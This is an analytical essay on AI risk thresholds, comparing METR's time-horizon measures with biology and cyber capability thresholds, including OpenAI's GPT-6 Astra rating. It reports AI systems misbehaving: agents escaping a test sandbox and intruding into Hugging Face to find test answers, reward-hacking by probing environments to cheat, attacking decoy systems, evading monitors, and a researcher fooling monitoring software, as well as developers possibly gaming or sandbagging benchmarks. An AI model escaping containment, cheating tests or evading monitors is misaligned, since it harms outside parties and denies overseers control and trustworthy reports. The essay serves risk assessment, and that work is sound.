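METR's first Frontier Risk Report came out in May 2026 and covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March. *Progress Report* (METR, 2026) summarises its finding that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR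 expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the following months.

METR based these conclusions on six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure. It also collected incidents in which agents had deceived people or gone beyond their instructions. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. The monitors could not read the researcher's notes, which would have revealed the attempt almost immediately. This matters because the most capable models at these companies still had to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, and a monitor could read it.

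The longest public horizon at the time was about 12 hours, although the companies' internal models may have been stronger. So METR found the beginnings of one danger at a horizon that was probably shorter than the 20 hours it had called safe. This was consistent with its earlier judgement, which covered research speed-up and replication outside the company, and METR had warned that other paths to disaster might exist. But a developer with only a 20-hour threshold would probably have had no warning of this danger.

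Task length also failed to reflect differences between an agent's skills. METR found that agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, but were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an adversary would do. A rogue deployment could not last without those skills. Task length measured on software would therefore overstate the danger from an agent whose stealth lagged behind, and could barely reflect a sudden improvement in stealth.

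METR still tests new models and published an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. But METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* sets out three questions, none of which has a limit in hours. METR proposes to check a developer's internal incidents for signs of bad intent in its models, ask whether agents could do serious harm without being caught, and estimate how much AI is speeding up the developer's own progress.

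METR is also trying to measure research speed-up directly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a model-training script. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This figure can't be compared with the tenfold limit, because it compares two AI models and the limit compares AI with no AI. A study that included an unaided group could be compared with the limit without guessing how many hours of horizon correspond to a tenfold speed-up.

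The newer kinds of evidence are harder for outsiders to check. METR publishes its time-horizon code and data, so critics could refit the curves. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. A horizon threshold is cruder, but a regulator or a rival company could see whether a model had crossed it.

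### How much notice a steady trend gives

The best argument for horizon thresholds is probably that they make forecasting easier. Scores on single-domain benchmarks have a floor and a ceiling. GPT-5 scored about 75% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, which left later models only about 25 points to gain. It scored 2% on another test, a set of 20 problems that had each taken OpenAI's own staff more than a day to solve, and forecasters can't extrapolate much from a score that close to zero. With time horizons, testers can keep adding longer tasks and put the results on the same scale.

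If horizons keep doubling every d months, the time needed to get from a warning level w to a danger level D is:

notice = d × log₂(D / w)

The table below applies this to a working week of 40 hours and a working month of 167 hours. The fastest column shows what would happen if the current doubling time of 3.6 months halved.

| Warning level | Danger level | Doublings | Notice at 1.8 months | Notice at 3.6 months | Notice at 7 months |
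|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 40 hours | 1.3 | 2.4 months | 4.8 months | 9.3 months |
| 16 hours | 167 hours | 3.4 | 6.1 months | 12.2 months | 23.7 months |
| 40 hours | 167 hours | 2.1 | 3.7 months | 7.4 months | 14.4 months |

A year's notice would be valuable to a developer that has to build new safeguards, but the developer also has to know its model's current time horizon. METR's lowest and highest estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, about 11 and 270 hours, are 4.6 doublings apart. At the current pace, that is more than 16 months of progress, longer than it would take to get from 16 hours to a working month. A slower trend wouldn't help, because it would lengthen the notice and the uncertainty by the same proportion.

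METR points out that much of the uncertainty in its estimates is shared between models, since it comes from the choice of tasks. If the tasks make every model look twice as capable as it is, the measured growth rate is still right. A developer could therefore state its limit relative to an earlier model. A limit of "four doublings above GPT-5" would have meant about 37 hours on METR's old task set and 57 on the new one, so it would have changed with the test. Someone would still have to explain why the danger begins after four doublings rather than three or six.

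The past year provides a rough check on the forecasts. A forecast made in November 2025, starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, would have put a 40-hour horizon in March 2027 with a four-month doubling time and in February 2028 with a seven-month one. METR reported a horizon of about a working week in November 2026, about four months before the first date and fifteen months before the second, though the move to a different task set explains part of the gap. For a safety warning, predicting a capability too late is the worse error.

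### Where the trend could bend

METR named two things that could break the trend, an exceptional algorithmic breakthrough and a particularly large increase in computing power. AI could also break it by speeding up AI research, since the doubling time should then shrink as models approach the dangerous level. Forecasts of when models will reach a horizon threshold would then give the least warning of the danger METR most wanted to anticipate.

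Forecasters disagree about whether this is already happening. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled as a sign that it is. Simple extrapolation leads Mowshowitz to think the world may be less than a year from full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems drive their own further development. Mowshowitz sees no clear bottleneck, but allows that one could appear or that the estimates could be wrong.

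*METR Time Horizons*, an essay about METR's January 2026 update, makes the opposite forecast. It attributes the current pace, about tenfold growth a year, to a rapid increase in spending on reinforcement learning. Developers can multiply that spending quickly while it is a small part of their computing budget, but not once it is a large part. On this view, growth should slow in 2026 or 2027, perhaps towards the threefold annual rate seen before 2024. METR's November figure of 3.6 months per doubling shows no slowdown yet. Although the essay expects slower growth, its median forecast for artificial general intelligence was only three years away.

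Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* was more cautious when GPT-5's two-hour horizon was the newest evidence. It argued that most scenarios with fully automated AI research before 2028 would need a fairly large breakthrough, not just steady, fast progress. A working-week horizon in 2026 makes that less convincing, though full automation also needs the judgement that models still lack on METR's open-ended tasks. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, wasn't surprised that models fall short on these tasks and wants much more work on such tests.

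A formal limit could also change how developers behave. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks took between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025, and that the topics of those tasks were public. A developer could train its models on similar problems, even by accident, and raise its measured horizon without much general improvement. Companies currently have a reason to score high, but they would have a reason to score low if a high score triggered expensive safeguards. They could lower their scores by neglecting the same few kinds of task or by giving the model worse tools during the test.

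The disagreement over the trend matters greatly to anyone setting a threshold now. A developer that sets its warning at a working week and its danger level at a working month would have nearly 16 months to prepare if growth falls back to threefold a year. It would have until about July 2027 at the current pace, and until about March if AI research doubles the pace again.

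## Biological weapons thresholds: a case for measuring expertise

Domain thresholds have probably had their greatest practical effect in biology. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each put stronger safeguards on a new model because they could no longer rule out that it would help a beginner make a biological weapon. The best models of that year had time horizons of a few hours at most, so a 40-hour horizon threshold would not have triggered those safeguards. Whether that would have been a mistake depends on how much the models could help a novice, which researchers have since tested in a working laboratory.

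### One threshold in several wordings

The large developers use variations on a single threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), describes it as the ability to significantly help people with limited scientific expertise obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. There is no agreed definition of "significant", so each developer has to decide what counts.

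The baseline for comparison also varies. Anthropic's 2025 version compared the model with the online resources of 2023, while Amazon and Meta used currently available public tools. With a moving baseline, each new model may look only slightly more helpful than the last, even as the total help available becomes dangerous. A fixed baseline avoids this, but the Forum thinks it may be too inflexible in the long term.

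Anthropic's version also assumed an attacker who has funding and up to a year but starts with no specialised expertise. The attacker can persist without the model's help, so the model only has to supply the knowledge they lack. Other obstacles depend less on knowledge, as the table shows.

| Obstacle | Help from an expert model in short sessions | What long-horizon autonomy would add |
|---|---|---|
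| Knowledge | Explanations, plans and troubleshooting | The model does the planning and computer work itself |
| Hands-on skill | Some coaching | Little, unless the model controls laboratory equipment |
| Materials and facilities | Advice, but no access | Some help with administration |
| Persistence | None | The project needs less human effort |

The Forum warns that information alone may not be enough to overcome practical obstacles, such as getting access to a laboratory. It therefore treats the threshold mainly as a reason to investigate further or add safeguards, not as proof that a novice would succeed.

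### Two precautionary alarms

Anthropic started preparing its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections before any model needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not require them, but that the company expected later models might. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 as the first model under the new standard. One set of measures aimed narrowly at stopping the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the other made the model harder to steal.

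Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Opus 4 covers evidence including expert testing, virology tasks and trials of whether the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Based on this evidence, Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold, though it didn't conclude that it definitely had. Anthropic noted that its policy allowed a stricter standard than it was sure it needed, and that it might remove that standard's protections if further tests were reassuring.

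OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it rated ChatGPT Agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer, as High in biology and chemistry. This too was a precaution, since OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The product's new feature was its autonomy, but the threshold OpenAI applied concerned help for a novice.

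A horizon threshold would have had to be very low to trigger the protections at the time of Anthropic's decision. METR didn't report a horizon of about 40 hours until a year and a half later. But a one-hour threshold would already have applied to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had judged not to need the protections.

A time-horizon threshold also wouldn't have helped Anthropic identify what to guard against, because knowing that a model can work for two hours doesn't indicate which conversations to block.

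### Above the experts on paper

By early 2025, models were beating biologists on difficult written tests. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities from the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory troubleshooting (METR, 2026). A question may list up to ten statements, and a correct answer must identify all the true ones. The average expert scored 22%. In 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 47% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 57% for Claude Mythos Preview.

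Such scores measure a model's knowledge, but a novice also has to extract that knowledge and recognise bad answers. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether novices could do this on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Ten participants with backgrounds outside science, such as philosophy, alternated between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47, with technical backgrounds and programming skills, worked on longer problems under one condition or the other. Participants had up to 13 hours for some problems.

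Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. But the models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices weren't getting the full benefit of the models. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty obtaining information relevant to misuse despite safeguards, though few of them used Opus 4, which came out halfway through the study.

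### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), produced a very different result. It randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and AI models (77 people). Participants worked independently on tasks that stood in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The models included Opus 4 and o3, with their safety filters switched off, and GPT-5 was added during the trial.

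The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Almost no one completed all three, with or without AI.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| All three core tasks, forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| All three core tasks, actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |
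| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Growing cells, participants with near-full attendance | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference on the main measure was four people against five, which could easily be chance. The AI group's advantage in growing cells was clearer. It fell just short of statistical significance among all participants, but reached it among those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. People with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

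Hong, Kleinman and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval was 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling. They made this estimate after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the planned comparison. The trial was also too small for such low success rates. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

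So the result counts against a very large effect in mid-2025, but not against a moderate one. It is also uncertain how much a moderate effect would matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. By their estimate, risk rises much more slowly than laboratory success, perhaps because a trial like this leaves out several obstacles. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and never had to obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one project.

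An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory also tested skill rather than knowledge. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes how employees without laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a harmless test substance. The paper defines real uplift as raising a beginner's practical skills until they can do the work competently. By that definition, a high score on a written test isn't uplift. The pilot had no more than ten participants, so its method is more useful than its result.

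### Clumsy hands or bad advice

Tacit knowledge, the know-how people usually acquire by practising or watching someone else, may explain the gap between test and laboratory results. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. Using AI more also didn't predict success at growing cells. If hands-on skill was the obstacle, better answers from a model might not help much.

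Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that bad advice was also a cause. Their team came from the think tank RAND and from SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the Virology Capabilities Test. They went back through the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks, concentrating on a planning decision in the DNA task that participants could make entirely on a computer.

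In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials had requested the right ones. But many had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 people ended up with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore as high as 41%, rather than the 21% calculated from the original count. The 29 may have been more capable than the others, who might not have done as well with a correct plan. Even so, about half the people who requested materials had a plan that would have failed however skilled they were at the hands-on work.

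Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer made several of the consequential mistakes and handled poorly written questions better. They expect a new trial could find more uplift. In a separate SecureBio article, *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that biosecurity professionals rely too much on inexperience to prevent misuse, because some forms of misuse would need only basic laboratory skills.

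If the models of 2025 gave little practical help, a defender of horizon thresholds can say that the biology thresholds gave a false alarm that year, and that a 40-hour threshold would have been right not to trigger. A model that could handle only an hour or two of work might not be expected to help a beginner through a 156-hour trial. But judging by the transcripts, the models seem to have failed mainly because they lacked expertise and gave wrong answers at a particular decision, rather than because they lost track of a long project.

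The alarms seem to have been early rather than false. The lead time let Anthropic and OpenAI put safeguards in place before the models' advice improved, though the safeguards also blocked or delayed some legitimate work. The trial can't show whether the danger has begun or, if it has, exactly when. Repeating it with 2026 models could help, especially if some novices used agents that worked for hours and others could only ask short questions. The difference between the two groups would measure what autonomy adds to expertise.

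### Agents that do the work themselves

Novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues did worse than the models alone. This suggests that an agent that carried out a computer task from beginning to end could avoid some of a novice's mistakes, because the user wouldn't have to know which question to ask next.

GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes agents that can increasingly run some biological design work on their own. This lets more people use specialised tools that once required an expert. It also helps experts, who can test many more designs. A threshold based on help for novices would detect the wider access but could easily miss the gains to experts.

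Agents might also weaken controls on biological AI tools. Some developers withhold details of how their tools work, partly to limit misuse. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a test with SecureBio of whether coding agents can recreate such tools from limited published information. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) explains the concern that an agent able to do this could undermine restrictions on access. The task requires skill in programming and research as well as biology, so a test of virology knowledge would be a poor guide to whether an agent can do it.

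Laboratory work is harder to automate. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where agents turn written requests into experiments and operate the instruments. People still built the laboratory, prepared and restocked the supplies, dealt with some equipment failures and interpreted some results. The demonstrations covered only work with DNA and similar molecules, not living cells or animals. Turner points out that the person requesting an experiment may need little expertise, but that the system still relies on people who have it. A terrorist group would have to find those people or build such a laboratory itself.

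Anthropic's biology tests already measure some autonomy. Its May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 includes two long virology tasks in which an agent must complete a series of connected steps. The model scored 0.77 on one and 0.89 on the other. Anthropic considers 0.80 notable, and Mythos Preview passed that level on both tasks.

Another test in the same card, on analysing and designing biological sequences, compared models with 57 skilled people who had two to three hours. Opus 4.8 beat the 90th percentile at predicting how sequences would behave but fell short of the 75th percentile at designing new ones. Both skills were tested in the same short task, so a time horizon alone wouldn't have revealed this difference.

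Working for longer did appear to help, however. In a second version of the test, models received reports of eight earlier attempts and up to 24 hours to use their tools. Both Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview benefited, though not on every measure. Because the models received the reports and the extra time together, it's unclear which one helped.

### Anthropic rewrites its threshold for novel weapons

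Anthropic has a second biological and chemical threshold, for novel weapons. It changed the wording in May 2026.

| | Earlier wording | Wording since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses the model | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| What the model does | Significantly helps | Replaces one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists |
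| Scope of the work | Creating or obtaining a weapon and deploying it | The whole process, from design to deployment |
| Size of the harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Anthropic calls this a revision to "better track the threat model of concern" in the policy's list of changes, and a clarification in the Opus 4.8 system card. In the system card, it argues that its reasons for thinking earlier models were below the old threshold would also put them below the new one. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the thresholds are equivalent, because a model could be above the old one and below the new one.

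Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach and therefore weakens the policy. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic now presumes that a shortage of top specialists is the only bottleneck that counts, and ignores other ways a model could help. The criticism is fair about how much help a model must provide, but the new threshold is not strictly harder to reach, because it also covers smaller catastrophes. A model that could replace a specialist in creating a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 would cross the new threshold but not the old one.

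The difference soon mattered for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic judged that the model did not cross the new threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The old threshold described similar help, but also required the potential for damage far beyond COVID-19. Anthropic again concluded, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 fell short of replacing rare expert talent.

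All of these models already have the safeguards for known weapons, so crossing the threshold would mean extending existing protections. Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. It also recommends that the industry as a whole adopt defences that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to break reliably.

The revision moves the threshold towards expertise. The team can supply the money, laboratory and persistence, but the model has to supply expertise that only a few people have. Autonomy could still help a model qualify, since replacing a specialist throughout a project takes more than answering questions. But a model that could work for weeks with only ordinary knowledge of biology would not cross the threshold. OpenAI's Critical level differs because a model can reach it just by fully automating the production of a known threat.

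Anthropic placed Mythos Preview below the threshold because the model had weaknesses in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and deciding which hypotheses to pursue. The model's time horizon would have helped little in assessing these weaknesses, because it was measured on tasks with checkable answers.

The new wording does not cover models that only speed up the work of attackers who are already experts. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic said it was uncertain how much the model might do this. An agent could save a team of experts months of routine analysis without replacing any of its specialists, and so without crossing the threshold for novel weapons. A horizon threshold might detect this, provided the developer measured the horizon on biological work rather than software.

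## OpenAI's Astra and the critical cyber threshold

In August 2026, OpenAI said that its upcoming model Astra might have reached Critical, the higher of its two thresholds for cyberattack. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, its first at that level. Critical is a domain threshold, but its definition also requires the model to work without human help. A few weeks earlier, other OpenAI models had broken into an outside company's systems during a test, and the only one with a known rating was one level below Critical.

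### Skill and autonomy in one definition

A model can reach Critical under OpenAI's framework in either of two ways. It can find "zero-days", flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and turn them into working attacks on many well-protected systems. Or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target. The table separates the framework's wording about cyber skill from its wording about autonomy.

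| Wording | What the model must do | Kind of ability |
|---|---|---|
| Working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" | Find unknown flaws, including the most serious, and build attacks that work | Cyber skill |
| "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Succeed against a range of well-defended targets | Cyber skill |
| "without human intervention" | Do this with nobody helping | Autonomy |
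| "novel strategies" | Invent an attack instead of repeating a known one | Cyber skill |
| "end-to-end" | Complete every step of the operation | Both |
| "given only a high level desired goal" | Work out the steps from a general aim | Autonomy |

Each route requires both skill and autonomy, so a model with only one stays below Critical. A model that could find almost any flaw, but only after an expert pointed it to the right part of the code, wouldn't qualify. The High level covers more of these cases, since a model can reach it by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws or by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets.

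Autonomy in this definition means a lack of supervision, and the definition sets no task length. A model would qualify whether it took ten minutes or a month to find the flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) paraphrases the first route more loosely, as finding and exploiting flaws without a person "guiding each step", which means a person could guide some of the steps.

OpenAI tested for autonomy directly. In trials described in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), security experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, then supervised it only for safety and to check its results. They couldn't suggest ideas or steer it away from dead ends. Astra compromised a widely used browser after 29 hours, but the experts then realised that this version lacked some of the public release's protections. They asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full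 control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user account.

Those figures are running times, not time horizons. Astra could use up to 64 subagents at once, so a 29-hour run could include more than 1,800 hours of agents' work.

The evidence for the rating is good but incomplete. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's own trials had two successes against hardened targets, a browser and an operating system, but whether that amounts to "many" systems is a matter of judgement. Still, OpenAI had much firmer evidence here than for its 2025 biology alarm, because Astra had produced attacks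 that worked.

### From capture-the-flag scores to a Critical rating

OpenAI had seen its models' cyber ability rise for a year. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27% on one such exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*. OpenAI's Fouad Matin told Axios that the "forcing function" was the models' ability to work for extended periods. He added that a well-defended organisation would easily catch brute-force attacks of this kind. OpenAI began planning as if every new model could reach High, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

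On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it had concluded the night before that it couldn't rule out Astra meeting the Critical cyber threshold. It paused internal work with the model where that work didn't meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggests that this could be the first time a leading developer has committed to slowing progress on its model because of cyber concerns.

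The best-known part of the slowdown, however, was a response to the break-in at the outside company. OpenAI stopped some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks so that it could secure its research systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the wider slowdown to both the break-in and the evidence about Astra. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

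OpenAI had promised to halt development at Critical, but smaller-scale work continued under the stricter controls. That may be consistent with the framework, but OpenAI was designing those controls only after the alarm. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and on 18 August it was still planning the revision. OpenAI had about six months of lead time after the High rating in February, but almost none after the Critical alarm.

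Some of the safeguards for Astra's release are specific to cybersecurity. OpenAI trained the model to resist attempts to get around its refusals. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI initially limited advanced security work to a small group of testers and planned to extend access to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. When asked for trial exploits, which defenders use to confirm that a flaw is real, Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks under normal settings and 92% under Daybreak Blue.

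Other safeguards apply regardless of subject. OpenAI wanted to guard against Astra attacking something on its own initiative as well as against malicious users. It therefore monitors Astra's reasoning and actions when customers let the model use tools, and it can pause or end a conversation. OpenAI warned that this may interrupt work unrelated to security, including long-running tasks. It said its internal monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

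Monitoring of this kind would also suit a horizon threshold, because it doesn't require the developer to know which field the harm will come from. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks deliberate misuse and a model's own misbehaviour are becoming harder to distinguish as models work alone for longer, which is a reason to want such monitoring. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes get past the company's monitors when testers told it to try.

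### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing internally how well several models could attack software. It had turned off the safeguards that normally block such work, to measure the most the models could do, and ran them in an environment meant to have no open internet access. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the models had got out of this environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intrusion. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI learned of the intrusion about a week after it happened.

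OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol played a smaller part, and Astra wasn't involved. OpenAI never planned to release the research model and has since deactivated it. The company had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports Pachocki's explanation that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. In late May, staff had also seen an agent reach the internet without permission, and OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs.

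OpenAI had rated Sol as High in cybersecurity. A week after the disclosure, it had not yet reviewed the research model under the framework. The framework covers models that OpenAI plans to release and significant agents that it uses internally. OpenAI can also assess a model during development if it forecasts a severe risk, but a company that underestimates a model is unlikely to make that forecast.

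Sol, then, had crossed the High threshold months earlier, and the weakness was in the safeguards that High required. It requires safeguards against misuse before external release, and against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal deployment, but a cyber test could apparently run without either. OpenAI had even warned of such an escape in its framework.

For the research model, the threshold may have missed a Critical capability. The agents devised a new attack on Hugging Face's live systems without human direction, which closely resembles the second route to Critical, though it's debatable whether those systems were "hardened" in OpenAI's sense. The agents also shared discoveries, which OpenAI thinks let them do much more than any one of them could have done alone. A test of a single agent might therefore have put the model below Critical even if OpenAI had rated it in time.

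Containment was probably the most important failure. A developer has to test a model before rating it, so the first dangerous-capability test takes place when the developer knows least about the danger. The test environment therefore has to contain a model much stronger than the developer expects. Measuring a model's time horizon carries the same risk. OpenAI later found that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

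Propensity also mattered. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they worked. OpenAI later used the hardest tasks to build decoy tests, in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assignment. Sol attacked the decoys in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra, the stronger model, never did.

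A capability threshold based on either domain expertise or long-horizon autonomy would rank Astra as more dangerous than Sol. That ranking is right if an attacker controls the model, but it may be wrong if nobody does. Still, the decoy result is only modestly reassuring. OpenAI has added a note to the system card that observing no failures doesn't establish that Astra is reliable in other settings.

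### Does cyber ability follow general ability?

If models become good at hacking mainly by becoming better agents, a threshold for long-horizon autonomy could partly replace a cyber threshold. But if hacking ability depends on cyber-specific training or knowledge, developers have to measure it separately.

The UK's AISI has measured time horizons on cyber tasks at an 80% success rate, with a fixed limit on how much text a model can process. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives two estimates of the doubling time: 8 months, made in November 2025, and 4.7 months, made in February 2026 for the period since late 2024. AISI also used METR's data to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks over a similar period. The similar rates are consistent with the same improvements driving both, but the two measures would move together to some extent anyway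 because many cyber tasks involve reading and writing code.

Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the trend. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks, each of eight hours or more, on every attempt. On another set of expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The two companies reached similar levels at about the same time, which suggests a broad advance rather than a special cyber programme at one of them. This is weak evidence, because both companies could have trained their models on hacking exercises, where a program can check the answer.

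AISI also uses longer exercises called cyber ranges, in which a model attacks a simulated network. One has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 16 steps. A later version of Mythos Preview finished the 32-step range in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second range that no model had solved before. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the models started with access to them, so these results show little about attacks on a well-defended company.

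Being able to work for longer clearly helps models on the cyber ranges. The AISI study *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The models got further when they could use more computing power on an attempt, with no sign of levelling off.

Models with equal skill on short tasks can also differ on long ones. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks but only matched Opus 4.5, which was three months older, on the ranges. A threshold based on capture-the-flag scores would place GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 at about the same level, although Opus 4.6 is better at sustaining an attack.

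This evidence favours including autonomy in a cyber threshold, as OpenAI did, but not replacing that threshold with one for general autonomy, because Astra's improvement over Sol was very uneven.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Long attack scenarios, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks in vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks in evasion | 51% | 52% |
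| Rebuilding biological AI models from published papers, share of published performance | 69% | 83% |
| Predicting how well variants of a virus shell package DNA, correlation with experiment | 0.529 | 0.528 |

The first three results come from Irregular, and the biology results from OpenAI's system card. Astra improved at long attacks and at rebuilding biological models, both of which involve a lot of programming. It hardly changed at evasion or at predicting the behaviour of virus shells, even though both scores had room to rise. A purely general improvement should have raised those scores too.

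Astra's ratings also varied by domain. OpenAI rated it Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement. A single time horizon in hours couldn't have reflected those differences.

Training can also unintentionally produce behaviour that matters for cyberattack. During a training run that contributed to the research model in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed the limits of their tools and environment to cheat. The training rewarded some of this cheating, including on a task that involved recreating a software package. OpenAI thinks those rewards may have made the model more inclined to use similar methods in the cyber tests.

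### Would a horizon threshold have warned earlier?

Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the capture-the-flag score rose from 27% to 76%, while METR's time horizon rose by only a fifth. On the illustrative slope used earlier for METR's curve, that increase in score would correspond to a horizon about twelve times longer. This gap counts against reading Matin's comment about extended working time as support for a horizon threshold.

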